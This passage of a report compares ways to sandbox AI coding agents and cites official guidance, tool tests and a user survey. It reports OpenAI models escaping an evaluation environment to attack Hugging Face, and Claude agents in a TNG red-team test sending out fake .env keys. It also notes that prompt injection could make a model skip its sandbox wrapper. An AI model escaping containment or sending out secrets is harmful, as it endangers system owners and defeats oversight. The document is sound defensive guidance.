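If Ana only wants a summary of the library's code, she can stop the agent from running commands. A plain container or a strict sandbox policy is then enough, because none of that code will run.

### A build server

A build server compiles and tests a project whenever someone changes it. It often holds the keys for publishing the company's software, so an attacker who steals them may also be able to attack the company's customers. NHIMG, a site about machine credentials, cites a report that 59% of the machines compromised in one large 2025 attack were build machines rather than personal workstations. That attack shows that build servers are worth attacking, though not how often they are compromised.

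Containers fit this work well because the project's tools are usually in an image already and nobody needs a home directory. Anthropic says a custom container is the most common path for organisations with such servers.

In *Developer Machine Sandboxing*, Elliot contrasts short-lived build machines with laptops, which collect years of credentials. Deleting a container after each job prevents credentials from building up but can't undo a theft during the job. The company should therefore run the agent in a job that has no publishing keys and publish from a separate job after someone has reviewed the changes.

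A server that builds code from outside contributors needs gVisor or microVMs, because a hostile job could attack the kernel that other jobs share. If every job already gets a new virtual machine, an OS sandbox policy inside it may be enough.

### A model evaluation

People who test a new model often want it to try as hard as it can, sometimes at hacking. If it escapes the test environment, it may attack somebody else's systems, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face. It could also find the answers online and spoil the test.

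For work this risky, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust approach, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Such an environment would have had no link to the package server that OpenAI's models exploited. The NCSC also advises separating the agent from the supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

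Testers still benefit from running a virtual machine on the disconnected computer, because they can reset the virtual machine between runs. But because of the escapes Dinaburg reported, they shouldn't rely on it alone to contain a model built for hacking.

A hardened container with no network access is probably enough for a routine test of whether a model can fix ordinary bugs, provided the model isn't especially good at finding security flaws.

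### A service running many customers' code

When a service runs code for many customers, one customer's code could reach another's data, and any customer may be an attacker with plenty of time to study the sandbox. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code* classes Landlock, Seatbelt and bubblewrap as suitable for local use only. It also reports start-up times of about 90 ms for Daytona's containers and 150 ms for E2B's microVMs. Few people would notice that difference while waiting for a language model, so the usual complaint that microVMs start slowly is weaker here.

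Podala Narasimha's template for a sandbox on Kubernetes includes these two lines:

```
runtimeClassName: gvisor
automountServiceAccountToken: false
```

The first line runs the container under gVisor. The second withholds a token that Kubernetes gives containers by default for sending requests to the cluster's control system. In Podala Narasimha's design, every session gets a new sandbox, because a reused one could carry data or planted instructions from one customer to the next. The service can start some sandboxes in advance to shorten the wait. The design follows sensible principles, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works.

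Hardened containers may be enough for a company that runs only its own employees' code on data that all of them may see.

### Work that needs macOS tools or a GPU

A Linux container or microVM can't run Apple's development tools. Even SideKernel, which was built for Macs, is unsuitable for testing apps made with SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for app interfaces. A Seatbelt policy is therefore the practical choice for Ana's own iPhone project, and she should use one maintained as part of a product. For a stranger's iPhone project, a full macOS virtual machine is worth the extra trouble. Prasakis lists one tool that starts such machines, CUA, but calls it heavy.

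A container can share the host's GPU, which is usually simpler than giving a virtual machine its own GPU. NVIDIA says its agent sandbox, OpenShell, can run on GPU servers that have Docker. Docker's `--gpus` option gives a container access to the GPU without privileged mode. Code in the container still sends requests to the GPU driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel, so a container with GPU access is a poor choice for hostile code.

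GPU code from strangers should run on a separate machine or a service designed to run such code. *Agent Sandboxing* describes one such service, Modal, which rents out GPUs in isolated containers. According to Pillar Security, Modal uses gVisor.

### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance's lead instruction, which TinyFish quotes, is to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Reversibility is a good reason to let an agent work on a separate copy of a project, whichever sandbox it runs in.

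The NCSC followed in August with its own interim guidance. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that the guidance starts with how much freedom an agent needs. A person may approve each step, supervise from a distance or stay out of the process, and the controls should get stronger as the agent gets more freedom. The NCSC also says that agents should always run in a sandbox, with network connections closed by default where possible. A plain Docker container doesn't meet that advice because its network is open, and a new installation of Claude Code doesn't meet it because its sandbox is off.

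*HMCTS's Agentic Coding*, a standard for developers at the courts service of England and Wales, goes further by requiring developers to run agents in a dev container to isolate them from other workspaces. OpenAI and Anthropic consider their built-in sandboxes good enough for a supervised agent. HMCTS may still be right for its own staff, since one developer may have several sensitive projects on the same laptop, and a dev container by default hides the ones the agent isn't working on.

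The sources disagree most about whether agent code needs a separate kernel. Podala Narasimha requires one for any code that an agent generates. NVIDIA recommends one but does not require it. Anthropic suggests a virtual machine when a company's security policy requires kernel separation or when no sandbox on the host meets its rules. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of work each source has in mind. Podala Narasimha's agents manage clusters of servers, where one escape could affect a whole company. NVIDIA and Anthropic are mostly advising people who write code on their own machines.

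### Comparisons of sandbox tools

Amiet (2026), in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, a comparison that the security company Kudelski Security published on 23 November, covers four tools:

| Tool | How it confines an agent | A practical difference |
|---|---|---|
| nono | A Landlock or Seatbelt policy on the host | Its limits last for the life of the process |
| OpenShell | A container with Landlock and seccomp rules | Network rules can change during a session, but file rules can't |
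| Docker Sandboxes | A microVM | It passed 19 of Prasakis's 23 tests of everyday features |
| Microsandbox | A microVM | It passed 12 of the 23 |

None of the four is a plain container. OpenShell comes closest, but it adds a policy. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) recommends OpenShell, NVIDIA's own product. Winninger's paper gives more independent support, rating OpenShell broader and better tested than the paper's own prototype in everything except inspecting message content. According to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), a security team can change OpenShell's network rules to block a site without interrupting the agents at work.

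Isolarium can run an agent under nono or in a container. *GenAI development platform part 3 announcing Isolarium* (2026), written by the tool's developer, calls nono the lightest option but the least secure, because the agent can reach some of the host's files. It rates a container as heavier but more secure.

TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test from September 2026. The testers made a project with a `.env` file full of fake API keys and put more fake secrets outside the project. They turned off permission prompts and told agents running Claude models to escape. The agents tried to read both sets of secrets, write outside the project, use the network, send data out and run dangerous commands.

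- Claude Code's built-in sandbox on a Mac blocked the writes but not the reads, and the agent sent the entire `.env` file to an outside server.
- nono on Linux couldn't block a single file inside a directory that the agent was allowed to use. Landlock's rules have the same limit that left `.git` unprotected in Codex. Closing the network also took careful configuration.
- OMAC, TNG's own policy-based tool, blocked the `.env` file and all access outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy.
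- TNG's container hid the `.env` file and protected the host. The agent was root inside and deleted the container's files, but the host was unharmed.

The Claude Code result is surprising because Claude Code's documentation says the sandbox asks the user before a command contacts a new site. With prompts off, there may have been nothing to stop the connection, or the command may have run outside the sandbox. TNG doesn't explain the cause. It's worth repeating the test with a fake file before leaving Claude Code unattended.

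TNG made two of the four tools, and those two did best. TNG does not report the number of attempts, so the results are more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking.

### Putting a policy inside a container

Ana's container protects her laptop from the agent, but not the agent's login from the commands that run beside the agent. A policy inside the container can protect the login by giving those commands fewer rights than the agent has. However, bubblewrap may not start inside the container, and people sometimes weaken the container to make it work.

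Landlock avoids the problem because a program needs no special rights to use it. Ana could start an ordinary hardened container:

```
docker run --rm -it \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace \
  agent-image bash
```

Inside it, the agent's software could run the tests through landrun, a small tool that applies a Landlock policy:

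```
landrun --rox /usr --ro /etc --rwx /workspace \
  --env PATH make -C /workspace test
```

The tests can run the programs in `/usr`, read `/etc`, and read, write and run files in the project. (A real command would need a few more paths.) They can't open the agent's settings directory, which holds its login. They receive only one environment variable, so they can't read tokens stored in the others. Landrun also blocks ordinary web connections from the tests, but the agent can still contact its model.

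The agent's software has to add `landrun` to every command automatically. If the model had to type it, a prompt injection could make the model omit it. If the Landlock policy fails, the tests are still running in a container with no capabilities.

Now suppose that Ana wants to use Claude Code's built-in sandbox in a container, and bubblewrap won't start. She finds that this works:

```
docker run --rm -it --privileged \
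  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace \
  agent-image claude
```

Claude's shell commands now run under bubblewrap, but hooks and MCP servers run outside that inner sandbox, in a container that no longer confines them properly. If the container's user is root, a malicious hook can read the host's disks. Ana would have been safer with an ordinary container and no inner sandbox.

Claude Code has a better option for this case, the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, which lets its sandbox run in a container that has no extra privileges. The setting weakens the inner sandbox but leaves the container at full strength. The container's strength matters more because it confines the whole agent, while the inner sandbox confines only the agent's commands.

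Sakkinen, too, recommends combining the two, with a detailed policy inside a container whose system files are disposable. The policy is mainly there to protect files in the home directory. The container lets the agent use `sudo` without a password to install what it needs, and Sakkinen suggests running the container under gVisor. Under plain Docker, Ana's stricter settings are safer, because root in the container would make requests directly to the host's kernel.

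### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed people about sandboxes before building SideKernel, recruiting them from personal contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's online forums and Slack channels. Of the 80 who answered, 68 used coding agents:

| Use of a sandbox for coding agents | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one and stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
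| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the share among developers in general to be much lower. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security organisation, similarly says that many developers let agents act automatically with the developer's full permissions, though it gives no figure.

The survey may also miss some people who have a sandbox. Seven of those who had never used one said their agent's built-in sandboxing was enough. If all seven had it turned on, the share would rise to about 49%. Codex also sandboxes commands by default, and some of the 26 people in the survey who used it may have answered "never" without realising they were using an OS sandbox policy every day.

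Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered a sandbox, and 11 didn't know of a good option. Only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. A sandbox that is on by default would probably help these people more than a stronger one they have to find and install.

Six of the seven people who gave up said that the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. They had used containers, virtual machines or separate computers, but seven people are far too few to show that such tools drive users away. Of the 26 current users, 12 used Docker Sandboxes and 9 used a full virtual machine. Nine of the 26 reported no significant difficulties.

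A weaker sandbox can stop more harmful actions than a stricter one if it is used more often. Suppose a strict container would stop 95 of every 100 harmful actions, and a built-in policy only 70. If Ana uses the container in half of her sessions, it stops about 48 of every 100. If she leaves the policy on in nine sessions out of ten, it stops 63. She would have to use the container in about two thirds of her sessions to do as well. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally likely in every session. In practice, people often turn a sandbox off when a task needs more access, so the unprotected sessions may be the most dangerous ones.

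People also weaken sandboxes without turning them off. *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a developer whose tests fail because they can't reach a local database, and who keeps opening the network until little isolation remains. Putting a test database inside the sandbox would remove that reason to open the network.

For an agent on a laptop, a weaker sandbox that Ana keeps on is usually better than a stronger one she avoids, though she shouldn't give the agent more freedom than the weaker sandbox can safely contain. This tradeoff matters much less for a service with many customers, because the company running it chooses the sandbox and its customers can't turn it off.

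A company can use centrally managed settings to require Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which Anthropic says is the only kind of isolation that Claude Code enforces itself. A company can also provide a dev container in a shared repository, but developers can still start Claude Code outside it unless separate software controls which programs may run on their computers.
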